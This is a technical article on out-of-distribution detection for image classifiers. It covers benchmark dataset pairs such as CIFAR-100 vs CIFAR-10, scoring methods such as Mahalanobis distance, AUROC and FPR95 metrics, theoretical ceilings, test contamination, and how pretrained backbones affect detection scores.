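# Saturation of out-of-distribution detection benchmarks and the dataset pairs that stay hard

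## The detection task, the dataset pairs and the scores

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning model was trained on. An ordinary image classifier cannot reject an input, because it always divides a total probability of one among its known classes. An OOD detector gives each input a single score for how in-distribution it looks, and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. Researchers test detectors on pairs of datasets. The detector should accept images from the in-distribution (ID) dataset and reject images from the other. Researchers usually write the ID dataset first, as in CIFAR-100 vs SVHN.

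Suppose a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday classes such as trout, roses and wardrobes, is given a house-number digit from SVHN. A detector can reject the image because no CIFAR-100 class contains digits, or because it looks different in cruder ways, with a few strokes on a flat ground and no object or scene. It should also reject a saloon car from CIFAR-10, a sister dataset with ten classes, because CIFAR-100 has no class for cars. But CIFAR-100 does have pickup trucks, buses and streetcars, and the car image contains the features a network might use to recognise those (wheels, windscreens, a road underneath). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a standard test suite, trace both CIFAR sets to one parent collection, Tiny Images, so image style barely helps the detector either.

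In 2021, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan reported in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the best methods scored close to 99 per cent on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN but around 85 per cent on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. Guessing scores 50 per cent. They also tried the second pair themselves and estimated their own score at 96 per cent. That is a rough figure from a few motivated people, who only had to remember the ten CIFAR-10 classes and look for them.

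### What counts as out-of-distribution

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, asked whether a test example comes from a different distribution from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with naming the task. Taken literally, the question is too broad for most uses. A blurred photograph of a dog comes from a different distribution from a sharp one, but a classifier trained to recognize dogs should still label it "dog". For most tasks, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the test suite, therefore define an outlier as an image whose label is not among the training labels. Zhang and colleagues do the same, and count blurred or restyled pictures of known classes as in-distribution.

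Their formal definition requires a region in the joint space of images and labels that contains nearly all of the outlier distribution and almost none of the in-distribution one. Two datasets with no labels in common always meet this requirement, even if their images are identical, because the region can be everything with an outlier label. A detector receives only the image, so a dataset pair can be valid under the definition even when no detector could tell the two sets apart.

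### The datasets and how researchers pair them

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, according to *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky's official page for both collections. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 6,000 images: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 600, and both sets reserve 10,000 images for testing. CIFAR-10's automobile class includes SUVs, and its truck class includes only big trucks. Neither includes pickup trucks, which are a class in CIFAR-100. The two datasets share no class labels, but some classes in one are closely related to classes in the other.

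Either dataset in a pair can be the in-distribution set, and the choice affects the score. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), Ren, Fort and colleagues trained the same type of network from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. With the simplest detector, they got 89 per cent when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution set and CIFAR-100 the out-of-distribution set, and 80 per cent with the roles reversed. A likely reason is that a hundred-class classifier has low confidence on many of its own test images, so low confidence is weaker evidence that an image is out-of-distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-100 classifier misclassified about 21 per cent of its test images, against 5 per cent for their CIFAR-10 classifier.

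SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits from street photographs. The version in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue crops them to 32×32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR image. SVHN is commonly used as an easy outlier set for CIFAR. Textures, by Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2014), has 5,640 images of patterned surfaces under 47 descriptive terms such as "striped" and "scaly", and is an outlier set for both CIFAR and ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, shrunk to 64×64 pixels, according to galilai-group's *Tiny ImageNet* page. It is one of the harder outlier sets for CIFAR because its pictures show objects. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, all ordinary photographs that networks usually receive at 224×224 pixels. It is the in-distribution dataset in most large-scale tests.

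Zhang and colleagues combine these and a few others into the following pairs.

| In-distribution dataset | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K, or a 200-class subset of it | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

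MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, Places365 contains scenes, and iNaturalist contains plants and animals. OpenImage-O is a subset of the Open Images collection. The classes in SSB-hard come from the wider ImageNet-21k, and people picked the NINCO images by hand.

Near-OOD sets are supposed to have classes that resemble the in-distribution classes, and far-OOD sets are supposed to have plainly different content. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues relied on human judgement of content, calling a set near if it shows specific objects, as CIFAR does, and far if it shows digits, textures or scenes. They considered ImageNet's thousand classes too varied for this method, so they called an outlier set near if existing detectors did poorly on it. Near-OOD sets are therefore harder on ImageNet partly because they were chosen for being hard.

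The two versions of the suite also draw the line in different places. For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues put only Textures, MNIST and SVHN in the far group, and left out iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, which Zhang and colleagues later moved into it. For MNIST as the in-distribution set, they call FashionMNIST near because its pictures share MNIST's background style, although nobody would say that a shirt resembles a seven. Nor do the human labels always predict difficulty. In Zhang and colleagues' results for a small network trained on CIFAR-100, the simplest detector averages 80.3 per cent on the near sets and 77.8 on the far ones. (A numerical measure of closeness exists, the confusion log probability, which rests on how readily a classifier mixes up the two sets of classes.)

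### Five detectors

Here $x$ is an image and $z=f(x)$ is its feature vector, the list of numbers that a neural network (the backbone) computes from the image, usually just before the final classification layer. The in-distribution training set has $N$ images in $K$ classes. Every score below is higher for inputs that look more in-distribution.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the baseline from Hendrycks and Gimpel. It needs nothing beyond the classifier's own output, the softmax probabilities over the $K$ classes:

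$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_{k}\,p(y=k\mid x).$$

The method works surprisingly well, given that the probabilities are poor measures of confidence. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91 per cent. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of scenes an average of 72 per cent, but genuine CIFAR-10 images tended to get higher values. The detection score on that pair was therefore still 95, because detection depends only on how the images rank.

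Kimin Lee and colleagues took a different route in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They modelled each class as a Gaussian cloud in feature space and measured how far a new input lies from the nearest cloud. The clouds have separate centres $\mu_k$ but one common shape, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\mu_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} z_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^{T}.$$

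The (squared) Mahalanobis distance to class $k$, and the resulting score, are

$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z)=(z-\mu_k)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k),\qquad s_{\text{MD}}(x)=-\min_k \mathrm{MD}_k(z).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to differences in directions where members of the same class vary a lot. The 2018 procedure also shifted each input slightly towards its nearest class before scoring and combined the scores of several network layers. Later work mostly keeps just the formula, applied to the last layer before the classifier. Fort and colleagues include a factor of ½, which doesn't change the order of the scores.

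A label-free version ignores the classes and fits one cloud to all the training features, with a single mean $\mu_0$ and a single covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$\mathrm{MD}_0(z)=(z-\mu_0)^{T}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0),\qquad s_0(x)=-\mathrm{MD}_0(z).$$

Ren and colleagues combine the two into the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the whole from the distance to the nearest class:

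$$s_{\text{RMD}}(x)=-\min_k\big(\mathrm{MD}_k(z)-\mathrm{MD}_0(z)\big).$$

A two-dimensional example shows how the three distances differ. Suppose classes A and B have equally many images and are centred at $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$. Within each class, the covariance $\Sigma$ is diagonal, with variance 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. Pooling the classes gives a centre at $(2,0)$ and adds the variance between the two class centres, which is 4, to the first axis, so $\Sigma_0$ is diagonal with entries 5 and 4.

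A genuine but unusual member of class A at $(0,4)$ has Mahalanobis distance $0^2/1+4^2/4=4$ to class A. An outlier halfway between the classes, at $(2,0)$, has distance $2^2/1+0^2/4=4$ to both, so the plain score can't separate them. The label-free score ranks them in the wrong order, because the outlier sits exactly on the pooled centre and gets distance 0, while the genuine image gets $2^2/5+4^2/4=4.8$. The relative distance ranks them correctly, with $4-4.8=-0.8$ for the genuine image and $4-0=4$ for the outlier.

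Ren and colleagues found much the same on real features. They split the Mahalanobis distance for CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 into contributions from each principal direction of the feature space. Outliers lay further out than in-distribution images in the 120 directions of greatest variance. The two groups had similar distances in the many remaining directions, and the sum of these uninformative terms outweighed the useful ones. Subtracting $\mathrm{MD}_0$ nearly cancelled the uninformative terms and raised the score from about 75 to about 81 per cent. In a simulation where only one direction carried any information, the subtraction raised it from 83 to 100 per cent.

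The plain distance is still weak on near-OOD pairs. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports this again on the OpenOOD pairs. The relative distance, however, can miss outliers that are far from everything. In the example, an outlier at $(0,20)$ has a plain distance of 100, but its relative distance is $100-100.8=-0.8$, the same as that of the genuine image. This seems to matter little in practice. On the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 82.9 per cent for the relative distance against 69.4 for the plain one. Further training of a pretrained backbone on the in-distribution data does reduce the relative distance's advantage. With one backbone trained this way, Ren and colleagues found the plain distance slightly ahead, at 94.4 against 93.1 per cent on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10.

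Nearest-neighbour similarity drops the assumption of Gaussian clouds. Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the test image with every training image and keep the closest match:

$$s_{\text{NN}}(x)=\max_{i}\,\frac{f(x)\cdot f(x_i)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(x_i)\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. This score uses no labels, which makes it useful for comparing backbones, but it requires storing the features of the whole training set.

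### AUROC and FPR95

Plain accuracy is a bad measure of a detector. If one image in a hundred is an outlier, a detector that accepts everything is 99 per cent accurate. The field's main measure is instead the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the rate of correct acceptances against the rate of wrong ones as the threshold changes, so the AUROC doesn't depend on choosing a particular threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it more usefully as the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random outlier. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50 per cent, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 100 per cent.

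In an invented example, five in-distribution images score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40, and five outliers score 0.88, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. Pairing each in-distribution image with each outlier gives 25 pairs. The images at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all five outliers, and the other three score higher than every outlier except the one at 0.88. The in-distribution image therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 88 per cent.

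FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of in-distribution images, so lower is better. With only five in-distribution images, accepting four would be 80 per cent, so the threshold has to drop to 0.40 to accept the fifth. At that threshold the detector also accepts one of the five outliers, the one at 0.88, so FPR95 is 20 per cent.

Yang and colleagues use this convention, treating in-distribution images as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95 per cent of outliers. In the example, the detector must reject everything scoring up to 0.88 to catch all five outliers. That includes three of the five in-distribution images, so FPR95 becomes 60 per cent. The AUROC is 88 under both conventions. Anyone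 comparing FPR95 values across papers has to check which class each paper treats as positive.

All three lost comparisons in the example involve the same outlier, the picture at 0.88. If that picture turned out to show an in-distribution class and the testers removed it, the AUROC would be 100.

### Kinds of pretraining

Every detector except MSP works on feature vectors alone, so its success depends heavily on the backbone. In early experiments, researchers trained the backbone from scratch on the in-distribution dataset, which for CIFAR means 50,000 small images. Most of the recent gains come with backbones first trained on a far larger collection. Researchers then either freeze the backbone, leaving it unchanged, or fine-tune it by training it further on the in-distribution data. A frozen backbone with no classifier on top produces no class probabilities, so MSP cannot be used.

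Three kinds of pretraining are common in the literature. In supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the network learns to assign about 14 million images to some 21,000 labelled classes. Fort and colleagues used this pretraining with a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Self-supervised methods use no labels. Those in the DINO family train a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. Image-text models in the CLIP family learn from captioned images, 400 million in the original model and two billion in some later ones. CLIP learns to place an image and its caption close together in a shared space, so a user can score an image against the name of a class without any example images of that class.

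Fort and colleagues used a fine-tuned Vision Transformer to raise the score on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 from 85 to 96 per cent. A year later, Yang and colleagues complained that benchmark scores had passed 99 per cent, where a gain from 99.2 to 99.4 no longer has any value. Scores may have risen so fast because detectors got better at recognising unfamiliar classes, or because the new backbones had already been trained on those classes. The errors that remain on the hard pairs may reflect flaws in the detector or in the test's images and labels.

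## What a score near 100 per cent can and cannot show

Some dataset pairs have a ceiling below 100 per cent. If an image could equally well have come from either dataset, a detector can rank it correctly only by luck, however good the backbone. The ceiling depends on how the two distributions overlap.

### The best possible detector

Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the probability densities of an image $x$ in the in-distribution dataset and in the outlier dataset. The best possible score is the likelihood ratio:

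$$s^{*}(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

This follows from a lemma that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. Among all rules that wrongly reject a given share of in-distribution images, a threshold on the likelihood ratio detects the most outliers. Because this holds for every share, the ratio also gives the largest area under the curve, as *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) and *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) point out. The result holds for any kind of outlier, including new classes, corruptions and different domains.

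Suppose nine in ten in-distribution images and nine in ten outliers are unmistakable, and the remaining tenth of each comes from one common pool of ambiguous images. The best detector can go wrong only when it compares two images from the pool, which happens in 10 per cent of 10 per cent of comparisons, or 1 per cent. It gets half of those right by chance, so the highest possible score is 99.5 per cent.

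The overlap $o$ is the total probability that the two distributions share, here 0.1, and equals one minus the total variation distance, TV. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the best AUROC as $\tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2$, which is the same as $1-o^2/2$ and again comes to 99.5. The paper states this formula as an equality, but in general it gives only an upper limit. If a tenth of the outlier set is instead a random sample of ordinary in-distribution images, the overlap is still 0.1 but the best AUROC falls to 95. For a given overlap, the best AUROC can lie anywhere from $1-o/2$ to $1-o^2/2$.

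Computing the likelihood ratio requires both densities, but a detector that learns only from in-distribution images has no information about $p_{\text{out}}$. The obvious substitute is to reject images where $p_{\text{in}}$ is low. According to *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), this gives the best possible ranking if the outliers are spread evenly over the space, but not necessarily otherwise. In a toy example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), the only adjustable parameter in a model of the in-distribution data is its centre, $\mu$. The model matches the true distribution when $\mu=0$, yet the AUROC is highest as $\mu$ goes to minus infinity.

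An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose in-distribution inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and outliers follow one around 3, both with standard deviation 1. The likelihood ratio of in-distribution to outlier falls steadily from left to right, and its AUROC is 98.3 per cent. A detector that uses the true in-distribution density scores only 96.7 per cent, because it also rejects inputs far to the left, where there are almost no outliers. The density of a wrong model centred far to the left also falls from left to right, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio and scores 98.3 per cent.

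A score near 100 per cent shows that a detector's ranking suits one particular outlier set. A different ranking may be best for another set.

Researchers who have images from both datasets can find a lower bound on the ceiling, the highest score any detector could reach. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that an ideal classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio, whatever the proportions of the two datasets. The ceiling is at least as high as the score a real classifier gets on images it wasn't trained on. A low score proves little, because a better classifier might score higher.

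### Learning from in-distribution data alone

Ordinary detectors have to work without examples of the outliers. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a learning algorithm can still approach the best possible result. They consider a family of possible domains, each made up of an in-distribution part and an outlier part. An algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled in-distribution images and returns one rule from a permitted set $H$. OOD detection is learnable for the family if a single algorithm satisfies, for every domain $D$ in it,

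$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in H}R_D(h)\Big]\le \epsilon(n),\qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0.$$

$R_D(h)$ is the average loss of rule $h$ on a mixture of in-distribution images and outliers. In every domain of the family, given enough training data, the algorithm must get its average loss as close as one likes to that of the best permitted rule.

The training data also contain no information about the share $\alpha$ of outliers among the test inputs. From this, Fang and colleagues derive a necessary condition, which they call the linear condition:

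$$\inf_{h}R^{\alpha}_D(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_{h}R^{\text{in}}_D(h)+\alpha\inf_{h}R^{\text{out}}_D(h).$$

Roughly, the condition requires a single rule to be the best for both in-distribution images and outliers. It fails when the two overlap. In the example with the ambiguous pool, a rule that accepts the pool makes no mistakes on in-distribution images but lets in 10 per cent of outliers, while a rule that rejects it catches every outlier but also rejects 10 per cent of in-distribution images. If outliers make up a tenth of the test inputs, accepting the pool gives an error rate of 1 per cent and rejecting it gives 9 per cent. If they make up nine tenths, the rates are reversed. An algorithm without information about $\alpha$ must still return one rule, which will be far from the best for some values of $\alpha$.

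OOD detection is not learnable if the family includes a domain with overlap and the permitted rules can avoid each kind of error taken alone. Learning also fails over the family of all domains without overlap if the permitted rules have limited complexity (a finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees learnability in ordinary classification) and can accept unlimited numbers of inputs. Fang and colleagues, who prove these results, also show that a nearest-neighbour detector converges on the best result for far-OOD detection, where outliers lie at least a distance $\tau$ from in-distribution data, under some further conditions.

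These theorems concern error rates. The share of outliers doesn't affect AUROC, but Fang, Li and colleagues find similar limits for it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). These limits arise when the same in-distribution data could be paired with either of two outlier sets that overlap it in different places. The best ranking for one set conflicts with the best ranking for the other, and the training data don't show which set will appear.

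The theorems do not show whether a given pair, such as CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, is solvable. Fang and colleagues list this pair as a near-OOD benchmark, but they write only that some near-OOD tasks "may imply the overlap condition" and leave the feasibility of near-OOD detection as an open question. Their results cover the worst case in a family, whereas a benchmark is one fixed pair. The results also do not account for the amount of overlap. If one image in a million is ambiguous, detection can be unlearnable in their sense even though the best achievable score rounds to 100 per cent. "Not learnable" means that no algorithm is guaranteed to close the gap to the best possible rule, so scores may still be high.

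Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found the theory too pessimistic to explain why detectors work reasonably well in practice. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that the amount of training data needed may depend on the domain. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between in-distribution data and outliers is not enough, because infinitely many domains fit any finite sample but differ elsewhere. This result disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection is learnable if there is a fixed gap between the two, or if they don't overlap and one has a sufficiently smooth density. Their basic algorithm accepts an input only if it is not an outlier in any domain that fits the training sample. If the share of outliers is known in advance, detection can be learnable even for some overlapping domains.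 Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because benchmark data have such helpful properties. This is plausible, but they leave the question to future work.

### From AUROC to FPR95

An AUROC of 99 per cent sounds nearly perfect, but it doesn't tell a user how many outliers get through. A simple model gives an estimate. Suppose outlier scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and in-distribution scores follow the same distribution shifted up by $d$. The difference between a random in-distribution score and a random outlier score then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

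$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The threshold that accepts 95 per cent of in-distribution images lies 1.645 below their mean, so

$$\text{FPR95}=1-\Phi(d-1.645).$$

| AUROC (per cent) | Distance $d$ | FPR95 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1.47 | 57 |
| 96 | 2.48 | 20 |
| 99 | 3.29 | 5 |
| 99.8 | 4.07 | 0.8 |

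Over the last 0.8 points of AUROC in the table, the share of accepted outliers falls to less than a sixth of its earlier value. The step from 99.2 to 99.4, which Yang and colleagues dismissed as worthless, would lower FPR95 from 3.9 to 2.8 per cent in this model. FPR95 can still separate detectors near the top of the scale when their AUROCs are almost the same.

The formula closely matches at least one real result. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 96.7 and an FPR95 of 16.9 for EVA02-L, a large pretrained network, on ImageNet-1K vs NINCO. For that AUROC, the formula gives an FPR95 of 17.0.

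The formula for predicting FPR95 from AUROC fails when the two score distributions have different shapes, because AUROC depends on all comparisons between in-distribution and outlier scores, while FPR95 depends on a single threshold. Suppose 94 per cent of in-distribution images score above every outlier and the other 6 per cent score below every outlier. The AUROC is 94 per cent, for which the formula gives an FPR95 of 29 per cent. But the threshold has to drop below all the outliers to accept 95 per cent of in-distribution images, so the true FPR95 is 100 per cent. The formula can also overestimate FPR95. If 5 per cent of outliers have the same score distribution as in-distribution images and the rest score far lower, the AUROC is 97.5 per cent and the FPR95 is below 5 per cent, but the formula gives 13 per cent.

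### The ceiling on a contaminated test

Contamination can produce a group of supposed outliers that score like in-distribution images. Let $p$ be the share of the outlier set that in fact shows in-distribution classes, and assume that these images score exactly like ordinary in-distribution images. A perfect detector ranks every in-distribution image above all the clean outliers, which are a share $1-p$ of the set. It wins only half of its comparisons with the contaminated images:

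$$\text{AUROC}_{\max}=(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot\tfrac12=1-\frac{p}{2}.$$

If 100 out of 1,000 supposed outliers show in-distribution classes, a perfect detector scores 95 per cent. Its FPR95 is 9.5 per cent, because it rightly accepts 95 of those 100 images. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) likewise warns that even a perfect detector would have an FPR well above zero on most common ImageNet tests. When scores are close to 100 per cent, even a little contamination matters, because 40 such images in a set of 10,000 lower the highest possible score by 0.2 points.

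The formula depends on the assumption about scores. An in-distribution object in the background, or half outside the frame, may raise an image's score only partway to the level of a genuine in-distribution image. If every contaminated image scored between the clean outliers and the genuine in-distribution images, the AUROC would be 100 per cent, and ranking these images too low would count as correct. If they all scored above the genuine in-distribution images, the AUROC would fall to $1-p$.

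The assumption does fail in practice. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in about a quarter of the Textures images they checked. That would put the ceiling near 87 per cent, but EVA02-L scores 94.1 on that pair, so many of the contaminated images must score lower than typical ImageNet images. The value $1-p/2$ is better used as a warning about the size of the problem than as a hard limit for a particular test.

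### When a gain of 0.2 points means something

With 10,000 images on each side, an AUROC averages 100 million comparisons. These are far from independent, since each image takes part in 10,000 of them. The sampling error depends on how much the images differ in the share of comparisons they win. If $V_{\text{in}}$ is the variance of that share among the $n_{\text{in}}$ in-distribution images, and $V_{\text{out}}$ the variance among the $n_{\text{out}}$ outliers, then approximately

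$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{in}}}{n_{\text{in}}}+\frac{V_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{out}}}}.$$

With 10,000 in-distribution and 10,000 out-of-distribution images, the normal model gives a standard error of about 0.27 points at an AUROC of 85 per cent, 0.12 at 96, 0.05 at 99 and 0.02 at 99.8.

If two detectors score around 99 per cent on separate samples of this size, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.07 points, so a gain of 0.2 points is nearly three standard errors. If they score around 96 per cent, the same gain is barely more than one standard error. Researchers usually test both detectors on the same images, which tends to make the comparison more precise. They can estimate the standard error directly by resampling the images many times and recomputing the difference each time.

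Scores on smaller outlier sets are much noisier. Rozumnyi and colleagues show that the standard error of FPR95 at a fixed threshold is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$ with $n$ outliers, a bound of just under 2 points for their set of 655 images.

None of these figures covers variation between training runs. Retraining the same network from a different random start changes its features and therefore its score, even on identical test images. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With three runs per method, the difference between two methods' average scores has a standard error of 0.24 points, so a gain of 0.2 could easily be luck. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take 18 runs per method. A frozen backbone with a fixed detector gives the same score every time, but the result then applies only to that one set of weights.

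The calculation also treats images as the sampling unit. In CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the ten thousand outlier images come from only ten classes, so they give a precise score for those classes but much weaker evidence of how the detector would do on others.

When scores are near 99 per cent, a gain of 0.2 points on a large test is probably too big to be sampling noise, but it could come from one lucky training run. The gain deserves attention if it persists across enough runs and the outlier set has far fewer than 40 contaminated images in 10,000.

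### Rare outliers

A benchmark often contains about as many outliers as in-distribution images, but in many applications outliers are much rarer. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an outlier and a detector with an AUROC of 99 per cent processes a million inputs. At the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of in-distribution inputs, it catches 950 of the 1,000 outliers. But it also rejects 49,950 in-distribution inputs, so 98 per cent of its alarms are false. With an AUROC of 99.8 per cent, it catches 992 outliers, and 98 per cent of its alarms are still false.

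A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. If the detector rejects only one valid input in 1,000, it raises 999 false alarms. Under the normal model, it then catches 579 outliers at an AUROC of 99 and 836 at 99.8, so false alarms still outnumber genuine ones at both scores. If it rejects only one valid input in 10,000, most alarms are genuine, but the detector with an AUROC of 99 misses two thirds of the outliers.

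At these strict thresholds, the difference between 99 and 99.8 matters a great deal, but standard benchmarks measure it poorly. With 10,000 in-distribution test images, only ten determine where the one-in-a-thousand threshold lies.

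## The same dataset pairs tested with successively stronger backbones

Researchers can find out how much of the rise in scores comes from the backbone by keeping the dataset pair and the detector fixed and changing only the network. Fort and colleagues did this for the two CIFAR pairs in 2021. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and applied two simple detectors, the Mahalanobis distance and MSP. The earlier record on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, about 85 per cent, came from a hybrid of a classifier and a generative density model.

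### Fine-tuned backbones

BiT (Big Transfer) is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. The Vision Transformer (ViT) uses attention, which lets each patch of the image use information from the others. In ViT-B/16, "B" stands for the base size and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels; "L" in other model names stands for large. The hybrid feeds the output of a convolutional network into a ViT. MLP-Mixer also works on patches, but it combines their information with fully connected layers instead of attention. The scores are AUROCs in per cent.

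| Backbone | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller (R50x1) | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 95.5 | 85.9 |
| BiT, larger (R101x3) | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 | 94.6 | 85.3 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 | 97.9 | 96.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
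| Hybrid, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 | 91.7 | 96.2 | 92.1 | 98.5 | 97.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 94.7 | 98.0 | 94.3 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ViTs | – | 98.1 | 95.2 | – | – |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k was not enough by itself to beat the old record of 85, since the smaller BiT had the same pretraining and scored lower. Higher accuracy on the known classes did not guarantee better detection either. The larger BiT classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than ViT-B/16 did but scored 5.4 points lower at out-of-distribution detection, and on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 it did slightly worse than the smaller BiT.

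Fort and colleagues suggest that the architecture may explain the difference. Attention can't be the whole explanation, because MLP-Mixer does without it and nearly matches the ViT. The networks also came from different projects with different training recipes, and the comparison can't separate the effect of a recipe from that of a design. (A ViT pretrained without labels scored lower, though still above 85.)

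The far-OOD results, all for the hybrid backbone with the Mahalanobis distance, look different. FPR95 here treats outliers as the positive class.

| Outlier set | CIFAR-100 as ID: AUROC | CIFAR-100 as ID: FPR95 | CIFAR-10 as ID: AUROC | CIFAR-10 as ID: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR set | 96.2 | 18.7 | 98.5 | 6.9 |
| SVHN | 97.8 | 8.4 | 99.6 | 1.9 |
| Textures | 99.0 | 4.3 | 99.97 | 0.05 |
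| Places365 | 94.0 | 29.2 | 98.5 | 4.5 |

Earlier methods already scored close to 99 per cent on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, and the new backbone did not improve on that. It did improve results on pairs with more room for improvement, including CIFAR-100 vs Places365, where Fort and colleagues give 82 per cent as the earlier score. Places365 remained harder than CIFAR-10 for this network, even though the standard suite classifies scenes as far-OOD.

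### Frozen backbones and classification accuracy

Fine-tuning trains the network on the in-distribution classes and their labels, so these results reflect both the quality of the pretrained features and the effect of further training. Adaloglou and colleagues removed the effect of further training by keeping 25 publicly available feature extractors frozen. The extractors ranged from a ViT with 22 million parameters to one with 1.8 billion, and covered supervised training on ImageNet and ImageNet-21k, self-supervised training on ImageNet, and CLIP training.

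They tested each backbone on four pairs: the two CIFAR pairs, ImageNet vs NINCO, and ImageNet vs ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images from ImageNet-21k classes outside ImageNet-1K. For each backbone, they measured the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score and how accurately a vote among the 20 nearest training images classified the in-distribution test set. For each pair, they then fitted a straight line relating AUROC to this accuracy across the CLIP models. The line accounted for at least 92% of the variation in AUROC on all four pairs ($R^2 \geq 0.92$).

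That figure covers only the CLIP models. On the CIFAR pairs, the corresponding value was 0.82 for networks pretrained on ImageNet, against 0.95 for CLIP. The CLIP models form a fairly uniform family that differs mainly in size and training data, so accuracy may largely be a proxy for scale. Both measurements also depend on which training images lie closest to a test image, and that alone would produce some correlation. Among ViT-B backbones with different pretraining, the ranking sometimes changed from one dataset pair to another.

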